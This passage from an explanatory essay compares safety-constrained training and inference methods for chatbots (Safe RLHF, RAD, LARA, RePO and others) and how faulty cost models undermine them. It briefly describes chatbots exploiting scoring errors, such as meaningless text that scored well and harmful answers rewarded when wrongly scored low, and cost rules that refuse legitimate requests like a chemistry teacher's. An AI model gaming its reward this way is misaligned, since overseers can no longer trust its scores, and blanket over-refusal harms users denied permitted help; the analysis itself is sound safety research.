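Here Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs at rank q for the original and the trained chatbot. The integral includes only the ranks at which the trained chatbot's cost is lower. Suppose half of the original chatbot's answers cost −2 and half cost 4, and training changes these costs to −12 and 5. The cost of the lower-cost half falls by 10, which adds 5 to the integral, and the higher-cost half adds nothing. The trained chatbot passes any κ up to 5, although its harmful answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral doesn't by itself establish dominance.

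A designer can give the highest costs more weight, which brings RAD closer to a CVaR limit. But the standard is still relative to the original chatbot. If half of the original's answers were harmful, as with Alpaca-7B, a new chatbot could satisfy even true dominance while giving harmful answers to half of the prompts. The formula that Chittepu and colleagues use imposes a weaker safeguard against compensation than the one they describe, but it may still help in practice. They report that RAD produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, while remaining competitive in helpfulness.

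Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) leaves the chatbot untrained and changes only how it selects an answer. In its simplest form, described by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and a program picks the one with the highest value of

R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)

A small set of sample prompts determines λ. In the underlying theory, the average cost never rises as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which the average cost equals the limit. The KL penalty also removes the tie that stopped the right λ from giving the clerk the right policy. With β = 1, a λ of about 6.2 makes the clerk open exactly one file in ten, with no further constraint.

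For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. LARA would therefore choose an answer with a cost of 5 over one with a cost of −5 if the first answer's reward was more than 6 points higher. It trades helpfulness against harm at a fixed rate, which Chittepu and colleagues call a soft constraint. If every candidate is harmful, the program still has to pick one.

Smaller values of λ broke the average limit in the tests, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA did better than the other methods that don't train the chatbot, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

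The table applies each method's limit to the chatbot whose answers cost −10 half the time and +5 the other half. It assumes a limit of zero for every method except RAD.

| Method | What it limits | Does the chatbot pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Yes |
| HC-RLHF | Probability that the average cost is too high | Yes, with enough test prompts |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost, through a fixed penalty on the excess | Yes |
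| RAD | Total improvement in the distribution of cost | If the original chatbot was sufficiently worse |
| LARA | Average cost, through the choice among candidate answers | Yes |
| RePO | Cost of each answer, through a finite penalty | No |

### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods use the cost model's score in place of the harm itself. If C(x, y) is −1 for an answer that explains how to poison someone, even a strict limit allows that answer. RePO would put it in the safe group and train on it for helpfulness alone, so the error would make similar answers more likely.

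Such errors aren't rare. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Its choice of the more harmful of two answers matched people's choice about 70% of the time. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about 67% of the time. Their agreement on a single overall preference was lower, at 62%, so asking separate questions made the judgements a little more consistent.

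Pandit and colleagues trace some errors to the use of rankings. When people compare two harmless answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, which raises its cost. The safety labels lower the cost again, but comparisons soon outnumber labels. For example, five answers to one prompt have five labels and ten possible comparisons. In a small worked example with five answers, Pandit and colleagues show that a safe answer can end up with a positive cost.

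Without safety labels, a cost limit of zero has no fixed meaning. A ranking depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the same rankings equally well. HC-RLHF and LARA both train their cost models on rankings alone, which doesn't ensure that zero separates harmful answers from harmless ones. An average cost below zero may therefore not mean what the designer intends. HC-RLHF's statistical guarantee applies to the score regardless of where zero falls.

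Cost models can also react to words instead of meaning. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that it isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this reply as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement that scores answers from 0 to 1, using 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings.

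They then had experts check answers to 1,000 prompts. The old cost model accepted only 94 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers and rejected more than 600 that the experts judged safe. The new one accepted 786, and the experts judged 714 of those safe. These figures probably exaggerate the old model's faults, because in tests by Peng and colleagues, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project accepted 91% of that chatbot's answers. Either the choice of prompts matters a great deal or the two groups ran the model differently.

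The new cost model also accepted some unsafe answers. Of the 898 answers it accepted from the CS-RLHF chatbot, the experts judged 56 unsafe, about one in sixteen. A perfectly enforced ban on everything this model scores as harmful would still have let those 56 through. The model might do worse after further training, since rewarding the chatbot for helpful answers with low scores can also reward harmful answers that the model wrongly scores as low. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully, partly to prevent their chatbots from producing meaningless text that scored well.

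Such problems are hard to detect when the judge is another language model. Chittepu and colleagues found that changing λ clearly affected LARA's results when separate reward and cost models scored them, but hardly affected them when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was merging the two qualities. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may also have existed only in the cost scores. Human ratings would help settle the question.

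Someone also has to decide which answers count as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help a wrongdoer, whatever the user intends. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner who asked the same question would then get the same refusal. A stricter limit on these scores would apply this rule more consistently but wouldn't fix any mistake in it.

These errors differ morally from safety compensation, as the uncertain clerk differs from the lottery clerk. If a harmful answer scores −1, the designer has relied on a faulty cost model. If it scores +5 and the average limit lets it through, the cost model has scored it correctly and the rule has permitted it anyway. A better cost model reduces the first kind of harm under any of these methods, but the designer can count on keeping that improvement only when the limit applies to each answer. When the limit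 applies to the average, more accurate scores for harmless answers can create new credit, which training can then use to offset answers correctly scored as harmful.
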